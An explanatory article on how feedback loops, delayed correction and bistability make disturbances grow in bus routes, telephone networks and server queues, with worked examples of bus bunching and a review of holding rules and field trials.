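# Self-reinforcing instabilities in services run by automated dispatch: buses, ride-hailing, server load and AI agents

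## What makes small disturbances grow in a service system?

Automated dispatch uses software rules to decide which vehicle or machine serves which customer, and when. Transit agencies, ride-hailing companies and the operators of large websites depend on it. Each rule reacts to local conditions, such as the gap between two buses or the length of a queue. These reactions usually absorb small disturbances, but sometimes they amplify them. Buses that set out evenly spaced arrive in pairs, requests accumulate at one server while others are idle, or a website that slowed for a minute stays down for hours. The theory that explains these episodes is older than the services and comes from control theory, which studies systems whose outputs influence their own inputs, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

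### What the dispatch rules decide

Few passengers on a frequent bus route consult a timetable, but they notice the headway, the time between one bus and the next at the same stop. Dispatch controls when a bus may leave, usually by holding, which means deliberately keeping a bus at a stop to restore even headways. In the simplest version, which *A vicious cycle along busy bus corridors and how to abate it* (2024) takes as its starting point, a bus that arrives too soon after the one ahead waits until a set interval has passed, and a bus that arrives later than that leaves at once. This rule depends only on the time since the last departure, not on the crowds building up at stops further along the route.

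In a ride-hailing market, software matches each request with a driver, usually a nearby one, and raises the price when requests exceed available drivers. It uses the current positions of cars and the open requests, but has no data on requests that will arrive in the next two minutes or drivers who are about to log off. The best match for one rider can therefore take the last free car out of a district where several more riders are about to request one.

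Large computer services use load balancers, software that assigns each incoming request to one of a group of servers. Often several load balancers send requests to the same servers. Each then relies on slightly outdated load reports and has no count of the requests the others have sent since those reports.

A dispatch rule can work well with only a partial view of the network. Collecting the state of the whole network takes time, and the information goes out of date while it is being assembled. *Dynamic Alternative Routing* (Gibbens, Kelly and Key, 1988) described a decentralised way of routing telephone calls that needed only a small amount of local information, and British Telecom adopted it for its main network. Disturbances can grow when local rules create feedback loops, in which each decision changes the conditions that later decisions respond to.

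### Loops and gain

In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) define feedback as a connection between two changing systems in which each influences the other. This is a closed loop, and cutting one of the two connections makes it an open loop. Their early example is the governor of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls fly apart and a linkage closes the throttle, so the engine slows and the balls drop back. The steady speed comes from the engine and governor acting on each other, so, they warn, ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning about a closed loop tends to become circular.

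Dispatch creates the same kind of feedback loop. The positions of the buses determine which bus the rule holds, and holding that bus changes the positions. A system's gain is the size of its response relative to the size of the deviation. For example, a rule that responds to a two-minute error with a one-minute hold has a gain of 0.5.

Three mechanisms can make such a loop harmful instead of helpful. People often confuse them because all three can start with something trivial and end up disrupting the service.

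### Positive feedback

Positive feedback is a loop in which a deviation causes further deviation in the same direction. A familiar example is a loudspeaker howling when its own sound gets back into the microphone. When a bus runs late, more people are waiting for it, and boarding them makes it even later.

A disturbance grows if each trip round the loop multiplies the deviation by more than one, and shrinks if the factor is less than one. With a factor of 1.1, a one-minute delay becomes 2.6 minutes after ten rounds and 6.7 minutes after twenty. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to 21 seconds after ten rounds and seven seconds after twenty. The size of the original disturbance does not affect whether it grows, so an investigator who looks for a cause as large as the damage may find nothing. Growth eventually stops, and Åström and Murray note that saturation usually limits it. For example, an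 amplifier reaches full volume, or the next bus catches up with the late one.

### Delayed correction

A loop that counteracts deviations can also do harm if it acts on old information. Such delayed correction can overshoot and oscillate.

A short calculation shows how. Let x(n) be the deviation at step n, for instance the number of requests by which a queue exceeds its target. A controller removes k times the deviation it measures, so k is the gain. If the measurement is fresh, the rule is

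x(n+1) = x(n) − k·x(n)

and each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − k. It dies away for any k between 0 and 2. Between 1 and 2 the controller overshoots, but each overshoot is smaller than the last. Now let the measurement be one step old:

x(n+1) = x(n) − k·x(n−1)

This settles only for k between 0 and 1. With k = 1.2 and a starting deviation of 10, the two rules give:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
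|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh information | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Information one step old | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |

In the lower row, the controller does nothing at step 1 because no reading has come in yet. At step 2 it removes 12, which is 1.2 times the original 10, and the deviation falls to −2. A controller with current information would now make only a slight adjustment. But the next reading to arrive is the 10 from step 1, so the controller removes 12 again and the deviation drops to −14. The swings then widen, from 14 below target to 19 above and then nearly 26 below. At exactly k = 1, the deviation would repeat 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 forever. At k = 0.25 or less, it would fall to zero without overshooting.

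The limit for longer delays has an exact form. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, credits it to earlier work, including a 1976 note by Levin and May. If the information is d steps old, the rule settles if and only if

0 < k < 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

The upper limit on the strength of the response is 2 for fresh information and 1 for information one step old. It falls to 0.62 at two steps and to about 0.15 at ten. A response well below the limit for fresh information can therefore exceed the limit for information ten steps old.

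A feedback system becomes unstable once its overcorrection exceeds the initial error, according to *Stability*, a textbook chapter on feedback amplifiers from MIT OpenCourseWare. The swings then grow until a physical limit stops them, after which the system either sticks at an extreme or oscillates at a constant size. Rules without a middle setting are especially prone to this. Åström and Murray explain that a controller that is either fully on or fully off overreacts because a tiny change in the error moves the response across its whole range. "Send every new request to the shortest queue" is such a rule, and it can cause load balancers to crowd a single server.

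Delayed information can make queues oscillate even when customers, rather than software, choose which queue to join. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) models customers who prefer the shorter of several queues but have out-of-date information about their lengths. The queues even out when the delay is below a critical value, but oscillate indefinitely when it is longer. That critical value depends partly on what customers are told, and the paper tests announcements that combine a queue's length with its rate of change.

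Positive feedback and delayed correction call for different repairs. Under positive feedback, a deviation usually keeps its direction, as when a late bus gets later, while under delayed correction it alternates between excess and shortage. A milder correction rule or fresher data will calm those swings. Neither helps a bus route where no one is correcting deviations. That route needs an added push in the opposite direction, strong enough to bring the factor below 1.

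### Two stable states

Some systems can settle into either a good or a bad state under the same demand and with the same equipment. Small shocks fade, but a large enough shock pushes the system from the good state past a threshold into the bad one, where it stays after the shock has ended.

Telephone engineers encountered this problem decades ago. In *Bistability in Communication Networks*, Gibbens, Hunt and Kelly analysed a network in which a direct link joins every pair of exchanges. If a call's direct link is full, the network tries to route the call through a third exchange, chosen at random. This detour gives the call a second chance, but it occupies a circuit on two links instead of one. Later calls are then more likely to have full direct links and take detours too.

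One worked example is a telephone network with 11 exchanges, 120 circuits on each link, and enough demand to keep 115 of them busy on average if no call failed. The network lost 12% of its calls with detours, compared with 5% without them. At a lower demand of 100, and with up to five detour attempts per call, the same network had two stable states, one with little blocking and one with a lot. According to *Modelling Bistability in Telecommunications Networks*, the high-blocking state persists because even the calls that get through rarely get their first-choice route, so they keep using twice the capacity.

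Such a state can end by chance. In one simulated run by Gibbens and colleagues, the network stayed in heavy blocking for a while, then returned to light blocking on its own. Waiting for this is impractical in a large network, because the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of links. The remedy they analysed removes the second stable state by refusing detours on any link that is nearly full, which keeps the last few circuits for direct calls.

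Computer services have a similar problem called metastable failure, in which an overload sustains itself after its trigger has ended. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per step under a normal load of 30. One surge in demand caused only a brief disruption, but another left a backlog that kept growing after the load had returned to 30. They trace such failures to components that each stabilise themselves in isolation but destabilise one another when connected. The same description fits the telephone network, where offering a blocked call another route is sensible for each call considered alone.

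### Slack and the cost of running nearly full

Slack is capacity or time held in reserve above what average demand needs. Its opposite is utilisation, the share of capacity in use. Waiting time rises more and more steeply as utilisation increases. Brooker (2021), in *Latency Sneaks Up On You*, shows this with the simplest model of a queue, a single server with requests arriving at random. The average number of requests waiting or in service is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the utilisation, which gives 1 at 50% utilisation and 99 at 99%. By the same formula, the average rises from 4 at 80% utilisation to 9 at 90%. *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026) disputes the common belief among managers that 90% busy is only a little worse than 80%.

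The next table gives times in multiples of the service time, which is how long one request would take with no queue. The averages and 95th percentiles (the times that only one request in twenty exceeds) match those in USENIX's *Queues and You*. The last column follows from the formula.

| Utilisation | Average time in system | 95th percentile | Added to the average by one more percentage point of load |
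|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 4 | 12 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 10 | 30 | 1.1 |

The curve is steep because a server cannot save its idle time for later. Requests come in clumps, each clump leaves a backlog, and only spare capacity can clear it. Ten extra requests take about 20 service times to clear at 50% utilisation and about 100 at 90%, and by then the next clump has probably arrived. Real services differ from the model in many ways, and a large pool of servers or cars can run at higher utilisation than a single one before waits rise sharply, but the curve has the same general shape. In ride-hailing, the nearest free car also tends to be farther away when few are free, so every pickup takes more driving time. In the extreme, this leads to what economists call a wild goose chase.

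Brooker points out that this simple queue has no feedback loop, because clients send work on their own schedule however long the line is. A service can therefore be very slow without being unstable. But losing spare capacity raises the gain of any feedback loop that runs through waiting time. If clients resend requests when answers are slow, for example, one more percentage point of traffic at half load adds almost nothing to the wait and causes hardly any resending. At 90% load, the same increase adds about 27 times as much to the wait. A loop that damps disturbances when load is light can therefore amplify them when load is heavy, without any change to the code.

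Spare capacity also tends to disappear. When engineers make a system faster, its utilisation falls and waits shorten. But as Brooker describes, traffic then grows or the company removes servers to save money, and the long waits return.

### Is there a loop at all?

Many units can fail together without one failure causing another. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), citing police information, reports that more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the streets of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, some with passengers inside for up to 90 minutes. A single fault in something all the cars share would be enough to cause this. The report gives no evidence that one car stopped because another had.

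A disturbance reinforces itself if its outcome feeds back into its cause, so the test is whether cutting that path would have stopped the growth. San Francisco's holiday gridlock of July 2026 is harder to judge than the Wuhan case. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that Waymo's driverless cars idled in the jam until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours. This would be a loop if the dead cars kept others idling until those ran out too, which is plausible but an inference.

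An outage's duration also doesn't show whether the outage sustained itself. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 began with raised error rates in a database. Those error rates ended at 2:40 a.m., but the whole event didn't end until 2:20 p.m. A self-sustaining overload could explain the nearly twelve hours in between, but so could slow repairs.

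Whether a failure comes from a shared fault or a self-reinforcing loop determines what to fix. A shared fault goes away when someone repairs it. In a loop, the failure can persist long after the event that triggered it has passed, and a different event can later trigger the same failure. Bronson and colleagues therefore treat the sustaining loop as the root cause of a metastable failure and the trigger as incidental. Brooker quotes them with approval in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*.

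## Why do buses on a frequent route bunch together?

A late bus loses more time at each stop because more people are waiting for it. Fewer people are waiting for the next bus because less time has passed since the late one left, so boarding is quick and the second bus gains on the first. Eventually the two travel as a pair, with a long gap in front of them and another behind.

*A Dynamic Holding Strategy to Improve Bus Schedule Reliability and Commercial Speed* (Xuan, Argote and Daganzo, 2011) credits the first explanation of this loop to Newell and Potts, who published it in 1964, decades before buses carried GPS trackers. *Bus Bunching Along a Corridor Served by Two Lines* (Schmöcker, Sun and colleagues, 2016) reports that a 1964 field study in Adelaide offered some support, tracing the pairing of buses partly to variations in loading time. Automation therefore did not create bunching,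 which needs only passengers who keep arriving and a bus that waits while they board.

### How one minute of delay grows

Let b be the rate at which passengers arrive at a stop, multiplied by the time each one takes to board. If one passenger arrives each minute and takes 3 seconds to board, b is 3/60, or 0.05. Each extra minute since the last bus adds 3 seconds to the time the next bus spends at the stop.

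Let L(n, s) be the lateness of bus n at stop s, negative if the bus is early, and let bus n−1 be the one ahead. The timetable already allows for the usual amount of boarding, so only the change in headway matters, and that change is L(n, s) − L(n−1, s). Without random traffic delays, the lateness at the next stop is

L(n, s+1) = L(n, s) + b·[L(n, s) − L(n−1, s)]

In Xuan and colleagues' model without any control, each stop multiplies a bus's lateness by 1 + b if the bus ahead is on time. That factor is greater than 1 on any route that has passengers, so the feedback is positive.

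Suppose buses run every 6 minutes, b is 0.05, and one bus starts 60 seconds late while all the others start on time. Its headway is 420 seconds instead of 360, so one extra passenger boards and it reaches the next stop 63 seconds late. The bus behind has a headway of 300 seconds and one passenger fewer than usual, so it arrives 3 seconds early. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Stops travelled | Late bus | Next bus | Gap between these two | Bus after that |
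|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 s late | on time | 300 s | on time |
| 5 | 77 s late | 18 s early | 265 s | 2 s late |
| 10 | 98 s late | 47 s early | 216 s | 10 s late |
| 15 | 125 s late | 89 s early | 146 s | 30 s late |
| 20 | 159 s late | 152 s early | 49 s | 69 s late |

After 20 stops, a gap that should be 360 seconds has shrunk to 49 seconds. Two stops later it is less than a second. The gap shrinks more because the second bus runs early than because the first loses further time, even though nothing went wrong with the second bus.

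The result depends heavily on demand. Xuan and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for b. At 0.01, the gap after 20 stops would still be 272 seconds, but at 0.1 the second bus would catch the first by the twelfth stop.

Newell and Potts also counted the passengers who arrive while the bus is loading, which raises the factor per stop from 1 + b to 1/(1 − b). In the example, the late bus would then be 167 seconds behind after 20 stops instead of 159. Schmöcker and colleagues report that in this version the service can recover if b is below one half, as it should be in practice. But the bus that was late to begin with still gets later at every stop. The recovery is in the buses behind it, whose deviations at a given stop fade from one bus to the next. In the original example, successive buses at stop 20 are 159 seconds late, 152 early, 69 late and 20 early.

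### Full buses, overtaking and riders who switch

The linear model assumes that buses have unlimited room, call at every stop and never pass each other. It also assumes that passengers arrive at a steady rate and ignore the timetable. The assumptions about passengers are reasonable on frequent routes. *Comparing Bus Holding Methods With and Without Real-Time Predictions* (Berrebi, Hans and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work which found that riders tend to arrive at random when headways are under 12 minutes.

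A full bus can't take on the extra passengers who would delay it, so it leaves them for the bus behind, which then takes longer to load and gains less on it. Both effects weaken the feedback loop. But *A vicious cycle along busy bus corridors and how to abate it* points out that boarding slows as a bus fills, and that stop times vary more when some buses take almost nobody. A model without a capacity limit could therefore overstate or understate bunching.

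Overtaking alone has a limited effect on bunching. Xuan and colleagues argue that if one bus passes another, the model can simply renumber them. Overtaking matters more when passengers choose between buses. In *Modelling bus bunching and holding control with vehicle overtaking*, Wu, Liu and Jin (2017) simulated passengers who divided themselves among the buses at a stop according to the room on each. The emptier bus behind can then take some of the crowd and leave first. On simulated routes that also used holding, overtaking combined with this passenger behavior gave more even headways and shorter waits than the same holding rules without either.

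Drivers also travel at different speeds, and that alone can bring buses together. In *Bus bunching as a synchronisation phenomenon*, Saw, Chung and colleagues (2018) tracked shuttle buses on a 12-stop loop at a university in Singapore. One evening in April 2018, two buses that began on opposite sides of the loop ended up together. Without stops, one would have taken about 15 minutes per lap and the other about 18. When there are few passengers, the faster bus overtakes and pulls away. Above a critical value of b, the buses stay together because loading at the next stop delays the faster one long enough for the slower one to catch up. For two buses with lap times of 12 and 18 minutes, Saw and colleagues calculate a critical value of 0.028, about half the value of b in the worked example. Groups of four or five buses were common on the campus.

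### Why uneven gaps lengthen the average wait

Bunching makes passengers wait longer even if the same number of buses run. More people arrive during a long gap than during a short one, so most riders experience the long gaps. In a gap of length h, the number of arrivals is proportional to h and their average wait is h/2. Averaged over all riders, the wait is

W = (sum of h²) / (2 × sum of h) = (H/2)(1 + c²)

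where H is the mean headway and c is the standard deviation of the headways divided by their mean.

If a bus comes exactly every 6 minutes, the average wait is 3 minutes. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 10 minutes, there are still ten buses an hour, but five in six riders arrive during a 10-minute gap and wait 5 minutes on average. The rest wait 1 minute on average, so the overall average is 4 minutes 20 seconds. If the buses ran in perfect pairs every 12 minutes, the average wait would be 6 minutes, the same as with half as many buses evenly spaced.

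Crowding is just as uneven. *Empirical Analysis of Bus Bunching Characteristics Based on Bus AVL/APC Data* (Feng and Figliozzi, 2015) examined 115 weekdays of records from route 15 in Portland, Oregon, where morning buses ran every 5 to 7 minutes. On the busy middle part of the route, the first bus of a bunched pair carried almost 10 more people than a normal bus and 20 more than the bus behind it, though the pair's average load was normal. The average wait for a bunched pair was about half a minute longer than for other buses.

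### How much bunching do real routes have?

Authors disagree on how many vehicles make a bunch and how close together they must be, as Yuhas, Gunter and colleagues (2026) note in *Computing Headway Bounds under Worst-Case Bunching in Fixed-Line Transit Systems*. Feng and Figliozzi mostly used a gap of less than two minutes, while New York City's Comptroller used a quarter of the scheduled headway or less. Bunching rates from different cities are therefore hard to compare.

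The NYC Comptroller's *Life in the Slow Lane* (2025) measured bunching from live bus locations between June 2024 and June 2025, during the hours when a line should run at least every 10 minutes. The median bunching rate was 10.6% citywide and 15% in Brooklyn, and 14 lines had rates of 20% or more. Brooklyn's B12 had a rate of 23.2%, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Bus Line Letter Grades* (2025). If buses passed a stop at random moments, about 22% of the gaps would be short enough to count as bunching, so the schedule did little to keep buses apart on the B12.

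Traffic causes many of the initial disturbances. After New York began charging drivers to enter central Manhattan in January 2025, the bunching rate on lines serving that area fell from 9.9% to 8.1%. These figures compare five months before the charge with five months after, so the season may explain part of the drop, but lines outside the zone did not improve as much.

If the loop is at work, spacing should get worse as buses move along a route, and in Toronto it does. The *Bunching and Gapping Pilot Project Update* (2025) from the TTC, the city's transit agency, gives the share of vehicles whose headway was within 50% of the scheduled one. In a week of October 2024, before the pilot began, that share averaged 73% at the terminals of 11 bus and streetcar routes and 59% at points along the way. It was lower along the way on all 11 routes, and on the 7 Bathurst bus it fell from 84% to 62%.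 Steve Munro's later *7 bathurst update data to february 2026* (2026) describes spacing on the 7 Bathurst as unreliable from both ends of the line and even worse midway.

The same pattern occurs in other cities. On Portland's route 15, the range of headway deviations grew from about 5 minutes either way to about 8 as buses travelled along the busy section. *From Observation to Intervention* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) plots a day of GPS tracks from route 3 in Chengdu, China, where no one was holding buses. Many buses that set out at nearly even headways had bunched by the later stops.

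The passenger counts from Portland are better evidence of the loop than worsening spacing is. Random traffic delays would add up along a route even if boarding took no time, so spacing could worsen without the loop. The loop should produce full leading buses and half-empty followers, and traffic delays alone would not produce that pattern unless uneven headways changed how many people each bus picked up.

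### When buses queue for the stop

On very busy corridors, the stops create a second feedback loop. Many lines share a few berths, the spaces where buses load. If several buses arrive close together, the last ones wait for a berth, and a bus that has finished loading can be stuck behind one that hasn't. These delays make headways more uneven, so more buses arrive at the next stop in clusters and the queues for berths there are longer.

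*A vicious cycle along busy bus corridors* identified this loop in 2024 by simulating ten stops of the Guangzhou Bus Rapid Transit corridor in China, which carries up to 27,000 passengers an hour in each direction. The simulation used passenger counts and GPS travel times from the site. In the simulated rush hour, delays tended to rise from stop to stop, though they dipped at the quieter stops. They rose even between stops 4 and 7, where passenger numbers were nearly constant.

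Delay was greater at stop 10, at the far end of the corridor, than at stops 1 and 2, although stop 10 was less heavily used. Its traffic intensity (bus flow multiplied by average stop time) was 0.71, against 0.78 and 0.81 at the first two stops. High utilisation therefore can't explain the longer queues at stop 10, but irregular arrivals can. Raising passenger demand by 50% in the simulation, close to its pre-pandemic level, made the cycle stronger. The simulations also suggest that releasing buses onto the corridor at regular intervals would weaken it. These results come from a model with measured inputs and still need to be confirmed by observing queues on the street.

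### Dispatch rules that add to the problem

Buses can bunch without any software, but a rule for dispatching each bus without regard to the others can make bunching worse. In Portland, extra buses joined route 15 partway along during the morning rush. They left on schedule even if the bus coming from further up the line was late, so the two could start the busy section almost together. Nearly 15% of bunched trips first bunched at the stop where the extra buses joined, and no other stop accounted for more than 5%.

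Feng and Figliozzi conclude that irregular departures at the start of the busy section were the key cause of bunching, ahead of traffic and passenger demand further along. Two buses that left that stop less than a minute apart had a 70% chance of being less than a minute apart downstream. For buses that left 4 to 5 minutes apart, the chance was under 10%. The 70% partly reflects pairs that were already bunched and stayed so, but it does show that buses that started too close together usually didn't recover their spacing.

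Traffic signals can have a similar effect. Many cities give late buses priority at lights, usually judging each bus separately. Feng and Figliozzi cite earlier research that found both good and bad effects of signal priority on headways. If both buses in a bunched pair are late, both qualify for priority, and the extra green time can bring the second bus closer to the first.

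## What keeps buses apart, and at what cost?

A late bus can rarely make up time by driving faster in city traffic. Operators therefore slow down the other buses, or build spare time into every trip and let late buses skip it. Either way, making the service more even lengthens the ride for passengers already on board. Rules for when to hold a bus differ in the information they need and in how much of this extra time they use.

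### The main holding rules

In the formulas below, h is an arriving bus's headway, g is the predicted time until the following bus arrives, and H is the target headway. The slack d is the planned hold for a bus running exactly as intended. The gain α lies between 0 and 1, and b is again the extra loading time for each extra unit of headway. L(n) is the lateness of bus n at the stop, with bus n−1 ahead of it and bus n+1 behind. The formulas follow the common form that Xuan and colleagues gave the rules, and they leave out random traffic delays.

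| Rule | Holding time | Lateness at the next stop |
|---|---|---|
| No holding | 0 | (1 + b)·L(n) − b·L(n−1) |
| Timetable | until the scheduled departure | 0, if the slack is sufficient |
| Gap ahead | d + (α + b)(H − h) | (1 − α)·L(n) + α·L(n−1) |
| Gaps ahead and behind | d + (α + b)(H − h) − α(H − g) | α·L(n−1) + (1 − 2α)·L(n) + α·L(n+1) |
| Virtual schedule | d − (1 + b − f)·L(n) + b·L(n−1) | f·L(n) |
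| Self-coordinating | α·g | (1 + b − α)·L(n) − b·L(n−1) + α·L(n+1) |

The timetable rule is the most common because it is simple. If a bus is late by no more than the slack in the timetable, the rule removes the delay completely. A bus that is later than that leaves at once, still late, and has more passengers to load at the next stop. To prevent this, planners have to add a lot of slack.

In 2009 the transport engineer Carlos Daganzo proposed holding each bus according to the gap ahead of it, so that a bus following too closely waits longer. This works for small disturbances. But Daganzo and Pilachowski point out in *Reducing bunching with bus-to-bus cooperation* (2009) that beyond a critical gap, the following bus meets so many passengers that it can't catch up even without a hold, and the bus in front doesn't slow down for it. Their rule also uses the gap behind, so a bus with a large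 gap behind it slows down. They designed the rule to adjust a bus's speed between stops, and the table gives the equivalent holds. For this rule α must be below one half.

The virtual schedule of Xuan and colleagues is an internal timetable that passengers need not see. Whatever the other buses are doing, each stop multiplies a bus's lateness by f, a number between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. Xuan and colleagues prove that lateness stays bounded if the absolute values of the coefficients in the last column add up to less than 1. The rules based only on gaps fail this test, so they can keep buses evenly spaced while the whole line drifts away from its timetable. If a bus falls further behind than the slack can absorb, the operator delays the virtual schedule for every bus by just enough for that bus to keep up.

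Bartholdi and Eisenstein (2012), in *A self-coördinating bus route to resist bus bunching*, dropped both the timetable and the target headway. Under their rule, a bus at a control point waits for a fixed fraction, α, of the time until the next bus arrives. If α is 0.5, the bus waits four minutes when the next one is eight minutes away and one minute when the next one is two minutes away. They prove that on a loop with n buses and one control point, headways converge to T/(n − α), where T is the time to drive the loop without holding. If a bus breaks down, the remaining buses spread out to a longer common headway without instructions from a dispatcher.

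That proof assumes buses travel at a constant speed however many passengers they pick up. When Bartholdi and Eisenstein added the effect of boarding, buses that started badly bunched could stay bunched. The version they recommend therefore also sets a minimum time between departures. According to Xuan and colleagues, the rule keeps headways under control only at low to medium demand and with α near 0.5. On a route with a 6-minute headway, such an α means holding each bus for about three minutes at each control point, which is tolerable at the end of a line but not at every stop.

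### The late bus under control

Daganzo's rule for the gap ahead shows how holding weakens the feedback loop. If a bus is L seconds late and the bus ahead is on time, extra boarding would raise its lateness to (1 + b)·L at the next stop. The rule shortens its planned hold by (α + b)·L, which leaves

(1 + b)·L − (α + b)·L = (1 − α)·L

The b in the rule cancels the effect of the extra passengers, and α removes part of the original delay. With b at 0.05 and α at 0.2, each stop multiplies the delay by 0.8 instead of 1.05.

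The next table continues the earlier example, with a 6-minute headway and one bus that starts 60 seconds late, but now every stop is a control point.

| Stops travelled | Late bus | Next bus | Gap between these two | Bus after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 s late | on time | 300 s | on time |
| 5 | 20 s late | 25 s late | 365 s | 12 s late |
| 10 | 6 s late | 16 s late | 370 s | 18 s late |
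| 15 | 2 s late | 8 s late | 366 s | 14 s late |
| 20 | 1 s late | 3 s late | 363 s | 8 s late |

Without holding, the gap would have shrunk to 49 seconds by stop 20. The rule spreads the original minute of delay over many buses. Their lateness at any given stop still adds up to 60 seconds, but at stop 20 none is more than about 13 seconds late.

This recovery slows all the other buses. At the first stop the rule shortens the late bus's hold by 15 seconds, so the plan must include a hold of at least 15 seconds. Every punctual bus then waits 15 seconds at each stop, or five minutes over 20 stops. The late bus waits 3 minutes 46 seconds in all. With a gentler setting of α = 0.05, the planned hold can be only 6 seconds per stop, or two minutes in total, but the late bus is still about 22 seconds behind after 20 stops.

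New disturbances keep occurring on a real route, so Xuan and colleagues set the slack at three standard deviations of the calculated hold. The slack would then run short only about once in 740 times.

### How even should the service be?

Keeping headways perfectly even can lose passengers more time than it saves them. Daganzo and Pilachowski cite earlier formulas by Daganzo in which slack is sometimes worse than the irregularity it corrects. For an example route with a 5-minute headway, they estimate that timetable control adds about 60 seconds of travel time per kilometre, the gap-ahead rule 19 seconds and their own rule 14.

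Most of the reduction in slack comes from tolerating a little more variation in lateness. Suppose random delays between stops have a standard deviation of 10 seconds. In the model of Xuan and colleagues, with a b of 0.1, a rule that brings every bus back to schedule at every stop needs 33 seconds of slack per stop. Letting lateness vary 20% more cuts this to 20 seconds, and letting it vary twice as much as under full correction cuts it only to 15. When Xuan and colleagues instead minimised total waiting and riding time, the best α for the rule using both gaps was practically zero, which cancels the extra boarding time and corrects almost nothing else.

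*Combining Speed Adjustment and Holding Control for Regularity-based Transit Operations* (Imran, van Oort and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result for a service that is already regular. It simulates two bus lines in Almere, the Netherlands, that run every five minutes on dedicated lanes. Under timetable holding, the standard deviation of headways was 9 to 11% of the mean. The best speed-adjustment settings roughly halved it, but average travel time, with waiting weighted more heavily than riding, rose from 39 to 40 minutes. Because the buses were already evenly spaced, cutting the variation from 11% to 5% saves a passenger only about 1.4 seconds of waiting, by the formula for average waiting time.

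Holding can help more on a badly bunched route. Berrebi and colleagues used two months of records from route 72 in Portland, Oregon, to simulate holding at one busy stop, with α set to 0.5 in the rules that use it. In the table, c² measures how uneven the headways are, as in the earlier waiting-time formula. The last column gives the waiting time from that formula for an average headway of 7.5 minutes.

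| Rule at the control point | c² | Average hold | Implied average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (buses as they arrive) | 42% | none | 5 min 20 s |
| Timetable | 22% | 79 s | 4 min 35 s |
| Fixed minimum gap ahead | 7% | 255 s | 4 min 1 s |
| Self-coordinating | 13% | 180 s | 4 min 14 s |
| Gaps ahead and behind | about 13% | 98 s | 4 min 14 s |
| Predicted arrivals of all buses behind | 7% | 160 s | 4 min 1 s |

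The fixed minimum gap adds a lot of delay because each late bus pushes back the departure of every bus behind it. The rule in the last row, which Berrebi and co-workers had proposed earlier, finds the bus with the greatest delay relative to its place in line and makes each bus ahead of it absorb a share of that delay. Compared with a rule that uses only the two neighbouring gaps, it saves a waiting passenger about 13 seconds but delays a passenger on board by about 62 seconds. That can still be worthwhile if many more people are waiting further along the route than are riding through the control point, and the more even spacing partly persists downstream.

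Researchers' rules tend to do well in their own simulations. Xuan and colleagues found that the virtual schedule needed less slack than the rules based on gaps. In the Portland simulation, however, the virtual schedule left headways more uneven than the ordinary timetable did with anywhere from one to 32 control points, although it held buses for less time in total. Bartholdi and Eisenstein simulated Chicago's route 63 and got average waits of 3.9 minutes with their rule, 4.8 with a timetable and 6.2 with Daganzo's rule. These rankings depend so much on how the simulation is set up that trials on real routes are more informative.

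### Trials on real routes

Bartholdi and Eisenstein tested their rule on Georgia Tech's busiest campus route, a 3.3-mile loop in Atlanta with six buses and about 5,000 riders a day. Students at the two ends of the route calculated each departure from public arrival predictions, and drivers ignored the timetable. The average headway was 6 minutes, compared with 6 minutes 18 seconds and 6 minutes 28 seconds on the same weekday in the two preceding weeks, and headways varied less. The shortest headway was 2 minutes 28 seconds, while on a similar day under the timetable it was one second.

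In a second test, they removed one of three buses without warning. The gap grew to about 24 minutes, and then the two remaining buses settled at headways of about 17 minutes. These tests show that the mechanism works with real drivers and traffic, but a single day of regular service is little evidence of how large the benefit is.

The trial in San Sebastián, Spain, lasted longer. *Improving Bus Service with Dynamic Holding Control* (Argote Cabanero, 2014) describes how the operator Dbus used the virtual-schedule rule on lines 5 and 25, with f set to 0.895. Tablets beside the drivers counted down each hold. The share of buses arriving less than a minute after the one ahead fell from 6.84% in a month without control in spring 2013 to 3.51% in a month with control that summer. Between the same two months, the standard deviation of headways fell from 157 to 127 seconds.

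On the stretch that both lines share, the part of the average wait due to uneven headways fell by 40%, or about 14 seconds per passenger. Dbus had not allowed any change to the timetable, so the rule could not add slack along the route and mainly stopped buses from running early. The two months compared were in different seasons, the tablets also guided drivers between stops, and Argote Cabanero had helped develop the technology.

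### A learned controller in Chicago

A controller can also learn when to hold buses instead of following a fixed formula. In *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025) report what they believe is the first live use of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to control buses. They trained a neural network in a simulator built from Chicago's records of bus movements and passengers. The network's inputs were three successive headways, the bus's position on the route, its estimated load and the number of people boarding. It chose how long to hold each bus, in steps of 30 seconds, and was rewarded for reducing waiting time without adding too much riding time. In some training runs, the simulated drivers waited for between 50 and 100% of the time requested.

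Supervisors on two routes passed the network's recommendations to drivers. On route 81, they adjusted departures from one terminal for a week in October 2022, when 15 to 25% of trips were being cancelled because of driver shortages. Average waits were 8.7% shorter in the morning peak and 19.9% shorter in the afternoon than in the previous two weeks. The afternoon service also had 6% more trips, which would explain about six percentage points of the afternoon reduction.

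The result from route 66 is more convincing, though smaller. Over two weeks in November 2023, supervisors held buses at stops early in the route, and average waits fell by 5.8% even though 3.7% fewer trips ran. The slowest trips took no longer than before.

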